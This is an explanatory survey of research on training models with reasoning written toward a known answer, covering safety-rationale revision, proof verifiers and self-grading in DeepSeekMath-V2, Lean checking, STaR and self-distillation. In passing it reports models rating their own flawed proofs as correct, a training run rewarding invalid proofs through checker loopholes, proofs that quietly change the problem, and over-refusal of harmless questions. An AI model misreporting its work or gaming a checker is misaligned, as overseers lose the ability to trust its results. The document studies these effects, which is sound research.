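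Xie and colleagues credit R1-ACT's explicit judgments with reducing unnecessary refusals. A model trained on the full original dataset answered 81.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, compared with 49.8% for DirectRefusal and 49.2% for STAR-1. They don't report separate results on this test for models trained on restated data. Those results would help show whether losing the judgments matters.

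A high safety score after restatement is weak evidence that the detailed arguments in the original examples survived, because refusal takes very little training. s1.1-7B averaged 98.2% safe responses after training on ten of STAR-1's original examples and 98.4% after training on 1,000. Ten examples from DirectRefusal gave 89.3%. If ten examples can produce most of the effect, the arguments in the other 990 can have little influence on the score. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also reports that models trained on another model's safety reasoning can retain unsafe behavior from before the training.

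Alternatively, the model can write its own safety reasoning from the start. In ThinkSafe, the model receives a harmful request with a note that it is harmful and should be refused. A safety classifier checks the result, and the model then trains on it without the note. The reasoning is still answer-conditioned because the note supplies the decision, but the model isn't rewriting someone else's argument, so it can't drop parts of one. With this method, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average reasoning score rose from 74.5 to 77.2.

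### AIDSAFE: editing a discussion into one rationale

AIDSAFE, which Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon describe in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, gives its reviser much more freedom. One agent lists the possible intentions behind a user's request, and another drafts initial thoughts and a response that follow five safety policies. Two agents then take turns correcting and adding to this draft for up to three rounds, or until one agrees with the other. Finally, a refiner edits the whole discussion. Mixtral 8x22B plays every role.

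The refiner's prompt includes the request, the policies and the transcript, so unlike DGR's reviser, the refiner can compare the reasoning with the request and reject a bad argument. The prompt instructs the model to pick out the most important thoughts, remove repetition, overthinking and "potentially deceptive thoughts", and put the rest in a logical order. The model then rewrites these thoughts in the first person and writes a modified response. The finished rationale presents an edited discussion as one train of thought, so a reader can't tell which points the agents disagreed about.

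Refining shortened the reasoning from about 900 tokens to 600. Kumarage and colleagues write that it particularly improved adherence to the policies, but in their ratings adherence rose only for general questions, from 4.94 to 4.97 out of 5. On two sets of safety prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of the reasoning fell from 4.31 to 4.27 and from 4.47 to 4.24. Ratings of the final responses hardly changed. The differences are small, but the refiner may have cut some relevant policy reasoning along with the repetition.

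The researchers then fine-tuned two models on a mixture of safety examples and general ones. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave safe responses to 86.0% of unsafe prompts from real users, up from 31.0%. Training on safe responses without reasoning raised this only to 33.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was already fairly safe, resisted far more attempts to trick it, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 75.8% to 60.5%. Training on responses alone lowered accuracy more, to 55.7%. These comparisons test AIDSAFE as a whole, so they don't show what the refiner contributed or whether unedited discussions would have worked as well.

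AIDSAFE checks more of the content than DGR does. Its refiner writes the reasoning and the response together, and Claude rated their agreement 5.00 out of 5 for both sets of safety prompts. Kumarage and colleagues call their policy and agreement ratings "faithfulness", but the ratings measure how well one text follows another, not whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Claude also rated the refined reasoning without seeing the discussion it came from, so the ratings could have been just as high if the refiner had dropped the objection that settled the discussion and kept a different argument that followed the policies.

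## DeepSeekMath-V2: revising proofs whose steps can be checked

Mathematicians normally revise an argument while its conclusion stays fixed, because the problem states the theorem and they have to find sound reasons for it. EvolvR's reviser also has to support a given conclusion, but a reader can test the argument in a proof itself, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't.

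Suppose a model has to prove that the product of any four consecutive integers is divisible by 24. It writes: "The product is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 24." The theorem and both facts are true, but the inference is wrong, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. A reviser that only improves the flow might write a smoother sentence with the same gap: "As the product is a multiple of both 4 and 6, divisibility by 24 follows at once."

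A reviser that checks the step has to find another reason. Two of the four integers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8. At least one of the four is a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 24.

A filter that checks only the conclusion would accept all three versions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to find such gaps in proofs written in ordinary language, including its own, and to repair them.

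### Training a verifier, and a check on the verifier

The researchers first trained a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete proof that justifies every step scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. Citing a published result doesn't fill a gap unless the proof also proves that result. Closing a critical gap can therefore raise a proof's score from 0 to 1, even if the added sentence is clumsy, but improving the wording alone can't.

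For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a sample. The verifier then trained with GRPO, the method that Self-Rewriting also uses, and earned more reward the closer its score s′ was to the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a weakness. A verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 because of an error it has invented earns as much as one that finds the real error. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Its grade became part of the verifier's reward:

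R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis now gets no reward if its score is correct but all the faults it reports are imaginary.

The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores the verifier gave proofs were no more accurate than before. Checking only the scores would have missed this improvement in the reasons. But the verifier had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, so new grades from experts would be better evidence.

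The meta-verifier checks only the errors that the verifier's analysis reports. Under the meta-verifier's prompt, an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. Only R_score penalizes the verifier for missing an error.

### How the model learns to grade itself honestly

The researchers then trained a proof-writing model, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they prompted this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

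To correct this, the researchers made self-assessment part of the reward. The model writes a proof, then an analysis of it in the verifier's format, ending with a score s′ for its own work. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, the reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

The table works out the reward when the format is right and the self-analysis gets the top grade from the meta-verifier.

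| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When its proof is flawed, the model always gets more reward for reporting the flaw than for claiming the proof is correct. It gets still more if it repairs the proof before answering, because most of the reward depends on the proof's quality. But a report counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier, so the model still gets the full reward when both miss a gap.

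As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the faults they reported. If enough confirmed analyses gave a proof its lowest score, that score became its label. If no analysis found a real fault, the label was 1. This procedure entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

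### Proof scores over several rounds

At test time, the model writes a proof and a self-analysis, then receives both in a new prompt and revises the proof. It stops when it gives itself a perfect score or reaches the limit on attempts. The researchers tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 32 separate runs per problem. The verifier scored each final proof by majority vote over 32 analyses.

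| Measure | One attempt | Up to eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the final proofs | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Score of the proof the model rated highest | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Revision nearly doubled the average score in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, although most of the proofs were still far from complete. The second row shows that the model's ratings of its own proofs are informative, because the proof it rated highest for each problem scored better on average than the others.

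Better criticism may explain only part of the gain from revision. The model can write at most 128,000 tokens in one attempt, and on hard problems it often detects that its proof is invalid but has too few tokens left to fix it. A second attempt gives it more tokens. Writing 32 separate proofs and choosing the one with the best self-assigned score also did about as well (0.26) as revising a single proof up to seven times (0.27). Combining the two gave 0.42.

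These scores come from the verifier whose judgments trained the proof writer, so the two may miss the same errors. If both miss a certain kind of gap, a proof with that gap will score 1 in every round.

### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the researchers used far more computation. They started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round, they took the 64 best proofs and chose eight analyses of each, preferably ones that reported faults. The model revised the proof once in response to each analysis, producing 512 new proofs a round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

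Requiring 64 passes makes it unlikely that a flawed proof is accepted because the verifier missed an error by chance. If each reading has only a 5% chance of catching a certain gap, and the readings are independent, a proof with that gap has about a 4% chance (0.95^64) of passing all of them. But more readings don't help if the verifier can't detect the gap at all, and a search through hundreds of proofs may well turn up one with such a gap.

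Human grading therefore matters, and mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were good enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

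On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, the model scored 99.0% on the easier half and 61.9% on the harder half. Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 89.0% and 65.7%. DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs, and other graders marked Google's, so small differences in score mean little.

A specially trained verifier may not be essential. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system that uses only prompts to make existing models check and revise their proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. The same models had accuracies of 21% to 38% without this procedure, when the best of 32 solutions was chosen.

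A proof in ordinary language can also go wrong by proving a different statement from the one posed, even if every step is correct. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models sometimes subtly changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case.

### Revising against a formal checker

A formal checker removes the need to trust a language model to check each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians, requires proofs to be written in its own programming language.

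In the example of the four integers, a writer using Lean would have to derive "24 divides the product" from "4 divides the product" and "6 divides the product". The conclusion does not follow from those two facts, so Lean would report an error at that step. Adding comments to the file would not help, because Lean ignores them. Language models that judge proofs are easier to influence because they tend to favor detailed explanations. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a set of tests for such judges, therefore includes incorrect proofs with added comments that defend the faulty reasoning.

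Lean's error messages also help a model revise. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a Lean proof, read the errors and correct the proof. With 32 tries per problem, it proved 88.1% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. When each try included up to two rounds of correction, it proved 90.4%. On the harder PutnamBench, which has 644 problems, correction raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

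Some of this gain may come from the extra text that correction allows, up to 40,000 tokens per try instead of 30,000. Still, on MiniF2F, 32 tries with correction came close to the 91.8% that the model needed 1,024 tries to reach without correction, and they used much less compute. Self-Refine, which used no outside feedback, had gained almost nothing on word problems.

Formal provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. One method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the two kinds of checking. A model writes proofs in ordinary language and filters them by self-verification, and the surviving proofs guide a second stage that writes a proof in Lean. Only the Lean proof counts toward the score, so an error that self-verification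 misses can waste effort but can't cause a wrong proof to be counted as correct.

### Rewriting proofs that are already correct

Goedel-Prover-V2 repairs proofs that fail. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite Lean proofs that already worked, which is closer to refining a finished rationale. They entered a competition to make 60 proofs shorter and quicker to check. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol wrote only the proof, and a program attached the original theorem, so the model could not change what was being proved.

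The score for each rewrite was

S = ⅓ [100(1 − L/L₀) + 100(1 − H/H₀) + 100 c/k]

L is the length of the new proof and H is the computation needed to check it. L₀ and H₀ are the same measures for the original proof, and c/k is the share of the other required Lean versions that accept the new proof. If no other versions are required, the last term is 100. A new proof that failed in the main version scored 0. A new proof replaced the current best only if it scored higher.

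The model tried 13,429 rewrites, and Lean rejected 38% because they failed to compile. Some of these failures must be trivial, such as a wrong name for a library theorem, and the pressure to be brief encourages risky changes. Even so, a strong model that started from a correct proof often produced an incorrect one, and many of those errors could have gone unnoticed without the checker. Lean accepted all 60 final proofs, which were about 80% shorter on average.

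Deleting steps is also safer with a checker than it is in LIMOPro. If a later step needs a deleted one, the Lean proof no longer compiles and the original proof is kept. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) used the same safeguard with an open model in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* and won the competition's open-source track.

The safeguard ensures that a revised proof is valid, but not that it keeps the original argument. One of the 60 theorems concerns a collection of subsets of a finite set in which every two subsets overlap and no subset outside the collection overlaps with all of them. It states that the collection contains exactly half of all the subsets of the finite set. The original proof was 294 lines and 1,754 tokens long. The model's new proof is 27 tokens long because it uses a theorem already in Lean's mathematics library, of which this statement is a case.

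Both proofs are valid but use different arguments. Someone who wanted to learn the elementary reasoning would need the old one, and the competition's scoring doesn't reward keeping it. Rao and colleagues also found that separate runs often ended in quite different proofs with nearly equal scores. Even with perfect checking, the reviser can choose how to prove a fixed theorem, much as it can choose how to justify a fixed score in EvolvR. The difference is that every argument Lean accepts does prove the theorem.

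### What the checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the proof declares. This guarantee depends on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models helped people find several bugs in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Breitner then built a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The guarantee also depends on the software around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded invalid proofs until the researchers closed loopholes in their checks.

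Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means what its writer intended, so a person still has to check that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

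A proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it, so the proof doesn't have to record the search. The search for the 27-token proof took 298 candidates over 22 sessions, and the finished text contains no record of them. But a rationale meant to explain why a model gave a certain answer also has to be faithful to how the model reached it, and Lean can't test that.

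## STaR and the cost of reasoning toward a known answer

A rationale written with the answer already known can be a poor example for a student model that will have to find answers by itself, even though knowing the conclusion in advance does not make a proof any worse.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of showing a model the answer so that it can write reasoning to train on. The name stands for "self-taught reasoner", and many later training pipelines use some version of the method.

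### The STaR loop

Zelikman and colleagues had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten written rationales. They gave those ten as examples to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question. If the answer was right, the rationale went into the training set. If it was wrong, the model tried again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The researchers call this second attempt rationalization. For a question x with the correct answer y, the two attempts are

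(r, ŷ) = M(x), with r kept if ŷ = y

otherwise (r′, ŷ′) = M(x, y), with r′ kept if ŷ′ = y

STaR then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the rationales it had kept, used the new model to write the next set, and repeated the loop until the scores stopped rising.

Without the second attempt, the loop stalls, because the model gets no help with the questions it can't yet solve.

One example question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as the correct option. The rationale starts with the place where groceries go before checkout and concludes that it is the cart. The researchers remove the mark before adding such a rationale to the training set, so the model trains on a question followed by reasoning that appears to find the answer without help.

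### What the second attempt added in 2022

The benefit of rationalization depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. GPT-J trained to answer without rationales reached 60.0%.

On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it. This comparison gives almost no evidence about the effect of rationalization, because rationalization supplied only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems (0.5%), and the 10.7% result also came after ten more rounds of training.

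The effect was clearest in addition, where the model wrote out each digit and carry. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without it, the model had to learn shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones. Addition suits rationalization because there is only one correct way to fill in the digits and carries, and a model that knows the total has little freedom to write anything else.

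In CommonsenseQA it had much more freedom. One question asks where Billy might have been while he waited with a coffee for his wife to arrive from France. The dataset's answer is "train station." A model that had seen some hints during training wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." It had learned that the hinted option was always right, so its reasoning no longer had to support that option. The correctness filter accepts this rationale because the final answer matches the dataset's.

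As an alternative to showing the model the answer, Zelikman and colleagues considered letting it try the hard questions several times with more randomness. They found that this produced more right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and that models trained on them did worse. With a model as weak as GPT-J, showing the answer may well have been the better choice.

### The rationale as a hidden variable

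Probability theory gives a clearer idea of which rationales a student should learn from. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the rationale as a hidden variable, something that lies between the question and the answer but that the dataset doesn't record. The probability that a model answers correctly is then a sum over all the rationales it might write:

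P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) c(r, y)

Here c(r, y) is 1 if the rationale r ends in the answer y and 0 if it doesn't. To raise this probability, training should use rationales drawn from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives once the answer is known:

P(r | x, y) = P(r | x) c(r, y) / P(y | x)

The right-hand side contains only the model's answer-blind distribution and the correctness check. Suppose that a model given only the question writes a sound derivation 8% of the time, reaches the right answer through a mistake 2% of the time, and otherwise gets the answer wrong. The target distribution is then 80% sound derivations and 20% lucky mistakes. Rationales that state the answer in the first line and then work backward to justify it are extremely rare when the model hasn't seen the answer, so they remain rare in the target.

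Including the answer in the prompt is meant to sample from this target in fewer attempts. In the example, the model would need ten attempts on average for each correct rationale without seeing the answer, and a thousand for a question it solves once in a thousand attempts. When it sees the answer, it usually needs one. But the prompt also changes which rationales are likely, and the announcement in the first line may become common. P(rationale | question, answer) can therefore refer to either the distribution given by Bayes' rule or the one the model samples from when it sees the answer, and samples from the second may be a poor substitute for samples from the first.

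Phan and colleagues saw the substitution go wrong in one variant, where they trained a "guide" to write rationales with the answer in view. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The guide made the same mistake as the ordinary model, which couldn't see the answer. It calculated a loss of $10,000, then wrote the correct profit of $70,000 as its answer. Measurements over many problems showed that the guide differed very little from the ordinary model until the final answer, where it copied the one it had been given.

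TRICE keeps one rationale for each question and replaces it whenever a new attempt reaches the correct answer without being shown it. For some tasks, it generates the first rationale from a prompt that includes the answer. It does not do this for GSM8K, because doing so slowed training and made the results worse.

### The same problems with and without the answer

These observations suggest that showing the model the answer has a drawback, but neither STaR nor TRICE isolates it. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues at Korea University and Zoom published a test that does. They had Qwen3-8B write two chains of thought for each mathematics problem under each of two prompts. The first prompt contained only the problem. The second also contained the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts, the researchers kept the first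 correct chain from each. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the chains written without the answer and another on the chains written with it, using the same settings.

The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, Minerva contains university-level science problems, and the AIME figures combine the 2024 and 2025 contests.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind chains | Trained on answer-conditioned chains | Difference |
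|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on the answer-blind chains did not improve its score, which is unsurprising because the model was learning from its own correct work. Training on the answer-conditioned chains lowered the score, and the loss grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels to about 20 points on the two hardest levels combined.

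Small differences in AIME scores mean little. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, point out that a single question moves the score on one year's contest by more than three points, and repeating the test with different random choices can move it by fifteen. These effects are too small to explain a gap of 27 points, which was nearly the same in all three runs (26.7, 26.7 and 28.3).

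The researchers kept only problems that the model had also solved without seeing the answer, so the experiment measures the harm done by showing the answer when the model didn't need it. It excludes the hard questions that STaR's second attempt was designed for.

The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might by itself have hurt the student. To check, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained a student on these shortened chains. It scored 95.0, so removing part of the reasoning did almost no harm, far less than training on complete chains written toward a known answer.

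The damaged student had trained on shorter chains than the answer-blind student but wrote longer ones on the test, averaging 17,882 characters against 13,884. It never produced a usable answer on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Even on the problems where both students finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

### The instruction and the early announcement

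Unlike the first prompt, the second reveals the answer and asks the model to argue toward it. To separate the effects of these changes, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two neutral instructions, labeled "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7.

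Those last two figures may be slightly too low. The researchers trained the students for the neutral instructions with a memory-saving technique, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 in its one run, a point above the usual reference. Against that score, the losses would be about 2.5 and 1.9 points. Either way, most of the loss comes from the request to argue toward the answer.

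Lee and colleagues then looked for signs of such arguments in the text by checking whether the correct answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. It did in 26.6% of the answer-blind chains and 47.4% of the answer-conditioned ones. With the instruction to derive first, the figure was 36.0%. Some early appearances are not signs of such an argument, since an answer that is a small number can appear by coincidence and the model sometimes solves an easy problem immediately.

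To test whether the early statements matter, the researchers split the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 with an early answer and 497 with a late one, and trained a student on each group. The groups contain different problems, so they also trained students on the answer-blind chains for each group's problems. The first run gave the following results on MATH-500.

| Problems | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
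|---|---|---|
| Early answer in the answer-conditioned chain | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| Late answer in the answer-conditioned chain | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The answer-blind columns hardly differ, so the problems themselves were not at fault. The difference between the groups that remains after subtracting theirs is

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points

and over three runs it averaged 16.9. Chains with an early answer do most of the harm, but those with a late answer still cost 8.6 points, so discarding the first kind is only a partial remedy.

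Lee and colleagues also edited the 438 harmful chains by deleting the line where the answer first appears, typically 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2 to 88.8. This suggests that most of the remaining text was acceptable training material, even though it too was written with the answer known.

A plausible explanation is that the student learns to state an answer near the start of its response. The model that wrote the training text could do this safely because it had the answer, but the student has to guess and then generates reasoning to support that guess. In the damaged student's test responses, the final answer appeared early in 74.2% of wrong responses and 44.7% of right ones. This fits the explanation, although hard problems could also lead to both early guesses and wrong answers.

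If that is what happens, a reviser that moves a rationale's conclusion to the front might make the rationale clearer to read but much worse to train on. Human editors often make this change so that readers know where the argument is heading.

### Other models, code and the original use

The loss varied widely between models. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with eight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on its own chains. For each model, they calculated how much more often the answer appeared early when the prompt revealed it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no increase and lost 1.2 points on MATH-500, while Qwen3-1.7B showed an increase of 26.2 percentage points and lost 29.8 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between the increase and the loss was 0.96. Before training one of them, Llama-Nemotron-8B, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points,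 and the actual loss was 17.6. The sample is small and excludes a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained versions collapsed. Still, a developer could run this check on a small sample of text before paying for any training.

The harm also occurred when a model trained on another model's chains. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote the chains and 10.2 when GLM-Z1-9B wrote them. In programming, where the prompt revealed a reference solution and the filter ran the code against tests, scores fell by about 9 points on each of two benchmarks. Results were unstable for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's chains. In three runs, it lost 16.8 points, gained 0.2 and lost 4.0.

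Finally, Lee and colleagues followed STaR in showing the model the answer only for problems it had failed. For Qwen3-8B, rationales written with the answer made up 45.8% of the training set. The student trained on this set scored 91.2 on MATH-500, compared with 95.2 for one trained only on successful rationales written without the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, started at 79.6 and reached 90.7 with the answer-aided rationales and 92.2 without them.

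GPT-J gained 3.7 points from the same step on CommonsenseQA. It started with little ability to write rationales, so even weak examples could help, and the questions needed only a sentence or two of argument. The 2026 models already reason at length, and this step could make them lose that habit.

### When the prompt contains a whole solution

A reviser usually sees the earlier reasoning in its prompt as well as the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues studied help that goes beyond the answer in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026). In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a solution or other extra information, the student sees only the question, and training moves the student toward what the teacher would write. Robert and Qader describe such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

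Kim and colleagues measure the value of the extra information c as the uncertainty that it removes about a correct response y\*, given the question x:

I(y\*; c | x) = H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If c is empty, the value is zero. A complete solution with all its reasoning removes the most uncertainty.

They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, and had it answer them with four different levels of help. They also counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt or a change of direction: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

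| What the prompt contains besides the problem | Share correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its chain of thought | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with its full chain of thought | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The doubt words became rarer even after accounting for the shorter texts, falling from 14 per thousand tokens with no help to fewer than 5 with the full solution.

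In the second row, the model could see the answer and a short solution, yet reasoned for almost as long and with almost as much doubt as before. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a visible answer does little by itself. When given a full chain of thought to follow, however, the model wrote a brief and confident version of it, even though the prompt only told it to "correctly solve the original question". Rewriting an existing rationale most closely resembles this last condition.

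To see how training on such text affects a model, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses written without help and, separately, on 800 written with access to the full solution.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

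All 1,600 responses were correct. The first set changed little, but the second cut the model's AIME score by more than half. The responses in the second set were also much shorter, roughly 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, and the researchers did not control for length here, so some of the loss may come from teaching the model to stop too soon. Lee and colleagues' length control doesn't rule this out, because it involved a much smaller reduction in length.

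### Doubt as part of the reasoning

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the missing expressions of doubt. When a model solves a problem unaided, "wait" or "alternatively" often marks the point where it drops a bad approach. A model that already has the solution never tries the bad approach, so its text contains no example of abandoning one. A reviser told to improve the flow might remove such passages from a finished rationale, because they look unnecessary once the answer is known.

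In one of their examples, the problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The first condition means that the digits in each column add up to 9, and the second then means that the digits in the top row add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities. A model trained by self-distillation derived both facts but then left out the second, counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. It checked this answer against the sample grid in the problem, a test that any such count would have passed. A model trained with GRPO, which rewards correct answers and gives no solution to imitate, returned to the conditions several times and answered 45.

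The two training methods differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested the doubt words directly. They trained a model with GRPO but changed the advantage, the number that determines whether training makes a word more or less likely. Whenever the word was one of the ten, they used

Ã = min(A, −0.5)

where A is the ordinary advantage. Training therefore discouraged those words even in correct responses. The responses became shorter and accuracy fell, although by less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt does harm. It would be stronger with a control in which the penalty fell on ten equally common words that have nothing to do with doubt, since any such interference might disturb the model.

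Students still lost much of their accuracy when the researchers told the teacher to reason in full and include as much uncertainty as it could, which raised its use of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response. Self-distillation had also lowered the average entropy of the model's word choices from 0.378 to 0.248, so the model's predictions had become more certain, as well as its wording. A reviser that only added "perhaps" to a tidy argument would presumably achieve little, because the useful part is the reconsideration that follows the word.

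Later studies disagree about how closely doubt words correlate with accuracy. *MASS* (2026) reports that a standard form of self-distillation steadily suppressed these words, and that a gentler method kept most of them and gave better results. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), the standard method made doubt words more frequent. The paper's improved method produced shorter and more accurate answers with fewer doubt words, 12.1 per thousand tokens in correct responses compared with 16.4 for the standard method. Incorrect responses contained more doubt words under both methods, as one would expect if models keep revising their reasoning when they are stuck. The number of doubt words is therefore a poor target, since some reconsideration corrects an error and some only repeats a check that has already succeeded.

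How much doubt a student model needs also depends on the problems it will face. It can solve familiar kinds of problem confidently, but it needs to notice when a familiar method doesn't fit a new one. Self-distillation raised accuracy and shortened responses on a set of chemistry questions with only six kinds of problem, all of which appeared in both training and the test. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, the model quickly learned to solve them in up to eight times fewer words, but its accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell, and it fell most with the smallest training sets.

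### Rewriting the reasoning back

If answer-conditioned text is easy to produce but harmful, a second revision might repair it. Tang, Pan and colleagues trained a model to do this in *CoTranslator* (October 2026). They collected 35,700 pairs of solutions to the same problems. One solution in each pair was written with the answer in view, and the other was written without it and had passed the correctness filter. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to turn the first kind into the second. It sees only the answer-conditioned text, not the question or a separate statement of the answer, so it can't solve the problem afresh from the original wording.

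The researchers applied this translator to about 285,500 solutions and trained six student models on the results. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics problems. In the first column, the writer could see the answer but was told to hide this fact.

| Student | Answer-conditioned | Translated | Answer-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.7 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
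| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 36.9 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.7 | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.9 | 32.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

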